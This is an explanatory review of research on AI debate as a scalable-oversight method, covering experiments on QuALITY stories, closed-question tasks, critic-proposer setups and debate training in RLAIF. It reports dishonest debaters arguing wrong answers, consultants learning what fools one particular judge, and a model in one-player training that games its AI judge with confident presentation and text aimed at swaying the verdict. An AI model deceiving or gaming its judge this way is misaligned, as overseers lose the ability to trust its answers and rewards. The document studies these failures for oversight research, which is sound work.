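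Michael and colleagues expect the gap between debate and consultancy to widen as the experts improve, because better debaters would overlook less evidence while better consultants would hide more. But they concede that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that those in their experiment may have missed strategies that would have worked. Reading the transcripts cannot settle whether they did, because the reader would have to invent the better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

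### Model debaters selected to persuade

Khan and colleagues tested the prediction by making the debaters more persuasive in controlled steps. They used language models from late 2023, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. From a set of questions about Project Gutenberg stories, they kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and most readers with a time limit had not. They then paired each right answer with the best distractor.

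A debate has three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, with a limit of 150 words each. A consultant gets 300 words per round, so the judge reads at most 900 words under either protocol. Debaters put quotations between special tags, and a program marks each one as verified if it exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues consider this essential, because a judge who can't read the story could not otherwise distinguish the real story from an invented one in which the wrong answer is true.

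Best-of-N selection made the debaters more persuasive. At each turn the debater writes N versions of its argument. A second model, which like the judge has not read the story, reads each version next to a dummy reply in which the opponent merely claims to be right, and estimates the probability that the debater's answer is correct. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate. This selection doesn't require knowing the true answer. Having a critic suggest improvements to each draft was less persuasive than best-of-N for the same number of model calls. The gains from best-of-N levelled off at about N = 16.

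In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection played every expert, and the results were:

| Condition | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Fully informed | 92.5% | not run |

The model judge read every debate twice, with the two sides swapped, because its verdicts depended partly on the order. Without help it scored 48%, about what guessing would produce, so it apparently did not remember the stories from its training. Khan and colleagues repeated the model-judged comparison on 400 questions, about eight times as many, and debate again beat consultancy. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, debate recovered about 60% of the gap.

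For the human figures, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate's lead over consultancy was clear when the judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could question the experts themselves (p = 0.048). The unaided 60% comes from a later run of 480 verdicts on a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain compares different questions. Batches differ in difficulty, but human judges' accuracy stayed between 86 and 92% in earlier batches of debates with several versions of the debaters, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

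Khan and colleagues did not test human judges who could read the full story. They used the 89% that Pang and colleagues' readers scored on HARD questions, and treated it as a lower bound because every untimed reader had correctly answered the questions Khan and colleagues chose. The 88% for debate therefore doesn't show that debate closed the gap with fully informed judges.

Human judges also knew fairly well when they were right. At the end of a debate, they were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

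### Elo ratings and the honest side's advantage

To compare many debaters, Khan and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess, which turns wins and losses into a rating. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Debaters are rated relative to Claude 2.1 without any selection, which has a rating of zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection averaged 141 across the model judges, so it should beat the Claude baseline in about 69% of debates. A high rating reflects skill at persuading, whichever side the debater argues.

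Twenty debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection, competed against one another in debates on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each debater received an overall rating, a rating for debates where it had the right answer, and a rating for debates where it had the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive with the right answer, and the gap between the last two ratings grew as the overall rating rose.

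The next test used new questions and had each debater argue against a copy of itself, so both sides had the same skill and any advantage came from the answer. Judge accuracy, which equals the honest side's win rate in this setting, rose with the debater's overall rating. By the Elo formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the honest side. Accuracy also rose with rating when the judge was Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The more persuasive debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, which may be how their skill made judges more accurate.

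In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Selection improved them more when they were wrong than when they were right. The same pattern appeared in the rerun of the pixel game with its frozen judge.

The result has two limits. The model that selected the arguments was usually the same as the judge. When Khan and colleagues selected arguments with a different model, GPT-4's base version, accuracy was lower and less strongly linked to debater skill. The debaters had also been through training that rewards honesty, and they sometimes conceded when arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues think this is one reason to doubt that the result would carry over to a model that tries to deceive.

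Debater skill has a less consistent effect when people judge. Human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 (rated −60), than with GPT-4 in any batch. But their accuracy was nearly the same with both, even though the gap between the two ratings is larger than the gap between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. People and model judges are evidently persuaded by slightly different things.

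### Why the 2022 and 2024 results differ

The 2022 experiments and those of 2023 and 2024 used the same collection of questions but reached opposite conclusions. Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons: their judges could not read the story, their debates had no fixed length, and their judges could ask questions. Skill and checked quotations may also explain the difference. Some of these explanations are supported by direct comparisons with human judges, while the evidence for the others is indirect.

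Adding turns did little to improve judges' accuracy. Parrish and colleagues added a second round and saw no improvement. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with model judges, which were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges then got worse. Arnesen and colleagues, who trained their debaters, found model judges equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. The threat of another round may still discourage lying in an open-ended debate, but nobody has tested that separately.

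Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were exactly as accurate when they could steer the debate with questions as when they read finished transcripts, so debate's gain in accuracy does not require interaction.

Debater skill clearly affects the size of the effect, since GPT-4 in 2023 quoted little and showed no advantage for debate over consultancy. Skill is a less convincing explanation for the 2022 result, because the writers were professionals with money at stake and raters thought their arguments were good. Khan and colleagues also ran a first batch with plain GPT-4, not selected for persuasiveness, and human judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues had found no advantage with the same model, so the prompts and rules must matter as well.

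Every study used checked quotations, so their presence alone cannot explain why the results differ. The studies differed in whether the comparison group also saw them. In 2022 the comparison group saw the same quotations as the debate group, so the experiment measured what arguments add to quotations. In 2024 the unaided judges saw neither quotations nor arguments, so the experiment measured the combined effect of both.

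Khan and colleagues' check on their quotation system suggests that this difference is decisive. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge was least accurate in debates with arguments alone, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues had found the same ordering with people, for whom quotations helped and adding arguments then lowered accuracy by a few points. The two studies agree on the one comparison they share, and the later one looks positive because its baseline is a judge given neither arguments nor quotations.

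The judge's access to the story matters for the same reason. In 2022, judges with 90 seconds and the story open were right 62 to 70% of the time with no help, and they could click through to check a quotation in context. Judges who cannot open the story start near 50% and can learn about it only from the debaters. Parrish and colleagues had judges answer with the story hidden in the pilot for their second study, but they used that pilot to choose judges and set time limits, not to measure whether arguments help.

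| Study | Judge can read the story | Comparison group sees | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | For 90 seconds | Story and both sides' quotations | 68–72% | 72–74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | For up to 5 minutes | Story and both sides' quotations | 72% | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | No | One expert's case | 84% | 74% |
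| Khan and colleagues, human judges | No | One expert's case | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | No | Nothing | 88% | 60% |

The opponent still contributes something. Human consultants in 2023 showed slightly more new text per round than a pair of debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. The most common reason was that the judge never saw the decisive passage, which an opponent would have shown. The judges who did best in 2022 also had quotations from both sides. On this evidence, much of the benefit of debate on these stories comes from two people with opposite interests choosing what the judge reads, and rather little from what they say about it. In the pixel game, the debaters only chose what the judge saw.

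That conclusion is provisional because the test in which the judge saw only quotations, with the story hidden, used a model as the judge. Human judges may get more from the arguments, which can explain how a quotation fits the plot. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments partly because they thought people would find bare quotations unnatural. But 13 of the 16 judges who answered their survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

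Khan and colleagues finished their human trials in January 2024, and repeating the experiments with newer models would not be quite the same test. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. This is harmless in a debater, who is supposed to know the story, but a judge that has learned the plot in training doesn't need the debate. Anyone using a newer model as judge would first have to check that it still scores about 50% unaided.

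## Question answering when the judge sees the same material as the debaters

The quotations that helped judges so much in the story debates are of little use to a judge who can already read everything. Debaters can help such a judge only by being more capable, for example by following a longer chain of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same models in debates with and without a hidden text, so their results show how much of the gain from debate depended on hiding the text.

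### Nine tasks and four judges

| Type of task | Question sets | What only the debaters can see |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY stories; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with explanations (graduate-level science) | The article, or an expert's explanation of the answer |
| Closed | GPQA without explanations; MMLU (school and college exams); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods); PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles); GSM8KQA (school arithmetic solved with short programs) | Nothing |
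| Multimodal | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Nothing |

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each set, and every question had two options. For each arithmetic problem, a model wrote 32 programs, and the options were one that gave the right result and one that did not. For the logic puzzles, the wrong option was the correct chain of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped.

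Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round both sides wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each. For each turn, the debater wrote four drafts and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, including on the closed tasks, where no earlier study had shown this. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The comparison with a judge who answers alone was less favourable:

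| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it simply read the article. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate did not differ significantly from answering alone.

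Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so on closed tasks it had no disadvantage for debate to overcome. The two judges of intermediate strength best test debate's purpose, and they show a small gain or none. The one significant gain on closed tasks is also fragile, because with four judges tested, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

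Kenton and colleagues suspect that training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates, so a little training in judging might help. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower accuracy or make no difference, perhaps because weaker judges then ignored the better reasoning in the debate. These judges were models standing in for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* later used human judges, with debaters who again had no privileged access to the answers.

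### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Assigning the consultant its answer can make consultancy look much worse. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is assigned the right answer on half the questions, the judge is right on 80% of those and 40% of the rest, or 60% overall. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the closed tasks, the same judge scores about 74%. For a judge who would score 65% alone, consultancy seems to lower accuracy by 5 points in the first case and raise it by 9 in the second, although the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates in both. The real difference between the two cases is probably a little smaller, because the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average.

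Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. In open debate, where an opponent attacks the chosen answer, judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the choice was right and much better when it was wrong.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the choice is right. When it is right 84% of the time, debate has to gain more than five points on the wrong choices for every point it loses on the right ones to match open consultancy. Open consultancy was more accurate overall on the extractive tasks. On the other tasks, the two protocols were about equal when the judge was the strongest model, and debate did worse with weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate, because during training a weak judge most needs to notice when a stronger model is wrong.

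*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes the agent score difference, a measure that does not depend on how often the consultant is right. It is the log of the judge's probability for the true answer after an agent argues for it, minus the log of the judge's probability for the false answer after an agent argues for that one. The difference is how much higher an agent scores by arguing for the truth.

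If the 80% and 60% in the example are probabilities, the difference is ln(0.80/0.60), or about 0.29. For a judge who hears no argument and assigns the true answer a probability of 65%, it is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Open consultancy would therefore raise this judge's accuracy from 65% to 74% but would halve the reward for honesty, which matters if the judge's verdicts are later used to train the consultant.

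### Stronger debaters

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend on their extractive and closed tasks. They ran 512 one-round debates among five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 selection, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They gave each debater separate Elo ratings for arguing the right answer and the wrong one.

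All five debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill as it had in the story debates. On the extractive tasks, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On the closed tasks, the debaters had similar ratings and the judge's accuracy hardly changed, probably because a judge who sees everything depends less on the debaters. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect weakly promising.

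In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues varied the ability of both the judges and the debaters. They rated each model separately as a debater and as a judge, and compared these ratings with a rating of its general ability. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ both ratings stayed mostly flat as general ability rose. Engels and colleagues expected debater ratings to stay flat because the game is adversarial.

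They then estimated how well debate would work in a chain, where a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which supervises a still stronger one. If the first judge starts 400 rating points below the last model, they estimate that all the steps succeed 51.7% of the time with debate. The best of the three other oversight games they studied reached 13.5%. A rate of 51.7% is not much assurance, because a judge who guesses between two answers also wins half of its debates. The rate also falls as the gap widens.

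### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, goes further than open debate because neither debater has to defend an assigned answer. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge, which can see the problem and the solution throughout, decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

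The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require finding the rule behind a few example grids. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle solution is correct if its grid matches the answer exactly. The score is macro-F1, which penalizes a judge who approves everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone: proposer, judge | Debate minus consultancy, macro-F1 points |
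|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though with only 120 puzzles the gains on ARC-AGI-2 could be from about 6 to 26 points. The last two are indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to 3 to 5 points. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points, so the gains for the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

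In those pairs, debate lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and left the rate at which they rejected right ones about the same. This kind of improvement is more useful for training because rewarding wrong solutions trains the model to produce more of them, whereas failing to reward a right one only wastes an example. Adding a second, independent consultant did not produce the same benefit. On the programming problems, it made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

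### Why the critic must be better than the judge

Critics helped their judges in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution. In these pairs, the judge's score after seeing the critique came within 3 points of the critic's own. In the other two pairs, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was 0.7 points better. All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, as models often are, so this advantage alone wasn't enough to make a critic useful.

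A critic that is only as accurate as the judge adds nothing if the judge uses only its verdict. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions are right, the judge and critic each classify 70 correctly, both are as likely to err on right solutions as on wrong ones, and their errors are independent. On average, they agree on 58 solutions and are correct about 49 of those. They disagree on the other 42, where each is correct about 21, so the judge still classifies 70 correctly whichever verdict it follows when they disagree.

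| | Critic right on 70 | Critic right on 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 63 |
| Only the judge right | 21 | 7 |
| Only the critic right | 21 | 27 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 3 |
| Judge always keeps its own view | 70 | 70 |
| Judge always follows the critic | 70 | 90 |

The judge and the equally accurate critic disagree on 42 solutions, and each is right on half of them. The judge ends with 70 correct judgments whether it keeps its view, follows the critic or tosses a coin. If it follows the more accurate critic, it gets 20 more right.

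The calculation leaves out the reasons a critic gives. A judge who could settle two thirds of the 42 disputes by checking those reasons would reach 77, even with a critic no better than itself. In theory, then, the critic need not be a better classifier than the judge, but if it isn't, any improvement depends on how well the judge checks the reasons.

### Checking a claim or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues checked samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, the judges had done so in at least 91% of these verdicts after a debate. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%, and to 25% when it saw only the critic's opening. These judges summarised the critic's objection and weighed it against the proposer's word without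 testing it.

The team's forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, describes one case of each kind. In the first, the problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program treated s as impossible only when it was below n. The judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. A star-shaped tree reaches this minimum, since its root has a subtree of size n and the other n − 1 nodes each have one of size 1. The judge rederived the minimum, tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

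In the second case, a program failed only when n was 0, and the gpt-oss critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such case and would have printed 4. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

Kenton and colleagues had seen similar failures when they read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic-puzzle debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge's errors in the 12 TruthfulQA debates had more varied causes. In half of those debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer.

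### Rebuttals

Further rounds made almost no difference in the 2024 and 2026 experiments, although in debate theory each further round lets the judge settle harder questions. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect on accuracy. Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's first message, and in the three successful pairs the judge gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. One good objection was enough for a judge willing to check it, and more argument did not help the other judges.

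Both teams used off-the-shelf models that had not been trained to exploit an opponent's last answer. Their results don't show that rebuttals are useless in training, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that extra rounds help there when the judge is weak. But for a single verdict on a single answer, writing a solution, having one independent critic check it, and showing the judge both takes less compute than running extra rounds.

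### How much five pairs can establish

Elasky and colleagues call their condition a hypothesis that fits five pairs. In each pair, the critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment cannot show whether either alone would be enough. The type of task could also explain the results, since both pairs on ARC-AGI-2 gained from debate, compared with one of three on programming.

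The size of the gain also depends heavily on how well the judge does without a critic. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own test. Removing these instructions raised the larger Qwen pair's consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774, but its debate score only from 0.833 to 0.847. The instructions had been making the judge reject correct solutions. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every condition, partly because it gave more verdicts in a format the program could not read.

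Replacing the Qwen judge with one as large as the debaters likewise raised consultancy's score, to 0.805, and left debate's almost unchanged at 0.837. With both the critic and the larger judge, debate's lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Adding a critic to consultancy helped more than using a larger judge. The smaller judge scored 0.833 with a critic, while the larger one scored 0.805 without.

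Errors in the answer key can also distort the results. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, after a debate judges accepted 90% of the programs marked as wrong, against 30% when they saw only the program. The team traced this to faulty tasks, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for the dates in a range, including both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test marked them as wrong.

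### When two experts really disagree

Researchers can also avoid assigning answers by finding questions on which two models already disagree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 such questions from three sets of expert-level problems, keeping only those that exactly one model in the pair had answered correctly. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

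| Condition | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Each expert argues separately, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Experts may change their minds | 62.1% |

The judge's apparent 30-point gain from debate is misleading in the same way as the headline figure of 2018, because a judge working alone chooses among all the listed options, while debate narrows the choice to two, one of which is right. A random pick between the two would be right 50% of the time, so on average these debates gave the judges nothing beyond the two candidate answers. In 8 of the 12 combinations of question set, expert pair and judge, debate did worse than showing the judge two separate cases.

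Jiang and colleagues prefer the last condition in the table, which they call disagreement resolution. After each exchange, the experts look for the source of their disagreement, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge then accepted their shared answer almost every time. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two models settle on the right answer, rather than how well a weak judge supervises them. A judge who knew which expert was better on each question set and always followed it would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, whereas Irving and colleagues designed debate for systems that might not be.

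The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues tried judges of different ability with the GPT-4o and Claude pair. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger levels of judge. Gemma 7B in 2024 and the smallest Qwen judge in 2026 gained nothing from debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debaters no stronger than itself, did worse on closed tasks with debate than alone. When the judge sees the same material as the debaters, debate apparently helps only if the judge is weak enough to need them but can still check their claims.

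## Training language models to win debates before a fixed judge

Nobody had trained the debaters in those experiments to win, although Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. In self-play, one model repeatedly argues both sides, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make winning arguments more likely. The pixel game could use search instead, but language allows far too many possible messages to search.

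A judge's weaknesses matter most during training, because training makes every bad argument that wins more common. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the scoring while doing the task no better or even worse. When a judge gives the reward, this is called judge hacking, and the usual sign is that the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

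### Two early attempts on hidden stories

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about the QuALITY stories. As in Khan and colleagues' debates, the judge could not read the story and relied on checked quotations. Models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so Radhakrishnan had each side give one opening speech without seeing the other's. A single model wrote both speeches. Its reward for each was the judge's logit for the answer that speech defended minus the logit for the other answer.

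Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, so this judge was not fixed. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions but never given a debate, stayed at about 67%. The gap between the two judges therefore grew from about 6 points to about 11. The first judge's figures average over debaters of every strength, so the rise reflects what the judge learned.

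The debaters also improved, in that later versions beat earlier ones. But judges were not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger, which Radhakrishnan attributed to the limited ability of models at the time. Judges were much less accurate when one debater was much stronger than the other, although this affected the trained judge less than the untrained one.

A year later, Arnesen and colleagues found the link between debater skill and judge accuracy that had been missing, using a judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. They first fine-tuned the judge on the verdicts people had given in earlier debate and consultancy studies. Without this step, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with a consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained, which would have made consultancy an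 unfairly easy baseline for debate to beat.

They trained the debater with a modified form of direct preference optimization (DPO). In ordinary DPO, researchers collect pairs of responses, mark one in each pair as better, and adjust the model to make the better one more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This discards information about how much better the winner was. Arnesen and colleagues kept it by setting the strength of the preference for one speech over another to

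σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r₀ and r₁ are the judge's average final confidence in the debater's answer after each speech, and γ is 7. If the judge is 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the preference is about 0.80. At 62% and 60%, it is about 0.53, and the model learns very little from the pair.

To form the pairs, the model wrote two versions of each speech, and the debate continued from each version to the end. A two-turn debate therefore gave one pair in the first turn and two in the second. Covering both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

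The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against the other versions, compared with 31% for the version before DPO. Judge accuracy rose by 4 points when both sides used the stronger debater (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants who trained with the same method also became more persuasive, but the judge was no more accurate with them. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy depended mainly on whether it read a case for each answer:

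| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case for an assigned answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| The same two cases side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate come from the judge reading both cases, even though neither consultant saw the other's. The last two could come from rebuttals or from having trained against an opponent. Judges did equally well on one-turn debates, where nobody can reply, so the training seems the likelier source. Other evidence also suggests that the training mattered. Debaters quoted 96% more words from the story after training, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. When Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same speeches, its ranking of the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's.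 For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular model.

### A weaker judge and harder mathematics

These were small models arguing over assigned answers to questions about a hidden text. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed all three restrictions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is about reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to debate before a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks came from a private collection of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge saw everything the debaters did except their private reasoning.

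Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The team used the reference answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward:

| Type of training | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| One-player | The judge reads the proposer's solution |
| Debate with a critique | The judge reads the solution and a critic's attack on it |
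| Debate with a rebuttal | The judge also reads the proposer's reply |
| Verified rewards | A program compares the final answer with the reference answer |

The same model plays proposer and critic under different prompts. For each debate, the judge gives eight verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. If six accept it, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. To train both roles at once, the program picks one message in the debate at random, generates several versions of it, continues the debate to the end from each version, and updates the model on that message only.

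The proposer may choose any answer, but the critic's reward always depends on the judge rejecting it, which is an important departure from the 2018 game. When the solution is right, the critic can gain only by misleading the judge. The team accepts this because, as in the 2018 proposal, people would use only the first answer. In its post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. A solution that survives such attacks should be good.

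### Measuring whether the judge still works

The team measures judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It counts four kinds of verdict: correct solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and wrong solutions that it accepts (FP) or rejects (TN). Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A lenient judge accepts 76 of the correct ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. A stricter judge accepts 64 of the correct ones and only 2 of the wrong ones. Both give the right verdict 82 times, but the lenient judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.33 and the stricter judge's is 0.59. The difference matters in training because the lenient judge rewards most wrong solutions. The team defines reward hacking as a falling MCC.

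In one-player training, the reward rose steadily while the judge's MCC fell. The model's accuracy on held-out problems improved at first and then declined. Its solutions came to rely on confident presentation, unjustified steps, and text designed to influence the verdict directly. Text of this last kind appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

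With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The proposer still took shortcuts, but the worst behaviors seen in one-player training didn't appear.

### Deriving the 45%

| Type of training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-player | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate with a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
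| Verified rewards | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate raised accuracy 2.11 points above the one-player peak of 72.63%, and verified rewards raised it 4.67 points. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap (2.11 / 4.67). Earlier studies calculated the gap recovered in the same way, but from different quantities. The accuracy here is the proposer's, which is closer to selection accuracy than to judge accuracy. The baseline is one-player training instead of an unaided judge, and the ceiling is a model trained on the right answers instead of a fully informed judge.

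The share of the gap that debate recovered is less certain than the two-point gain behind it. If debate's peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be about 23%. If only the figure for verified rewards, which comes from a single run, dropped to its lower end, the share would be about 66%.

The team gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the one-player peak, but concedes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. It also picked each run's best step on the same held-out problems it used to report accuracy. The four debate runs differed in their length limits or prompts, which the team justifies by saying their peaks and training curves were similar.

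The plateau probably matters more than the extra two points. A developer with reference answers can stop one-player training at its peak. Debate is meant for tasks without such answers, where the developer can't see the peak and would probably train past it.

Debate needed more training steps, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer and partly because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two roles. Two simpler remedies did worse than ordinary one-player training. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking, and requiring short numbered steps lowered peak performance.

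### Why the judge's errors are easy to learn

The DeepMind team noticed that with verified rewards, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but with a judge, the gap in reward was small. When the team cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the gap with verified rewards widened, while reward hacking began sooner and carried over well to new problems.

The team's explanation is that a judge makes similar errors on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A model that has learned to solve one geometry problem may fail on the next, but a writing style that impresses the judge should work on both. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could spoil a model's behaviour on many others. The explanation also gives a reason to expect training to be a harsher test than the 2018 search.

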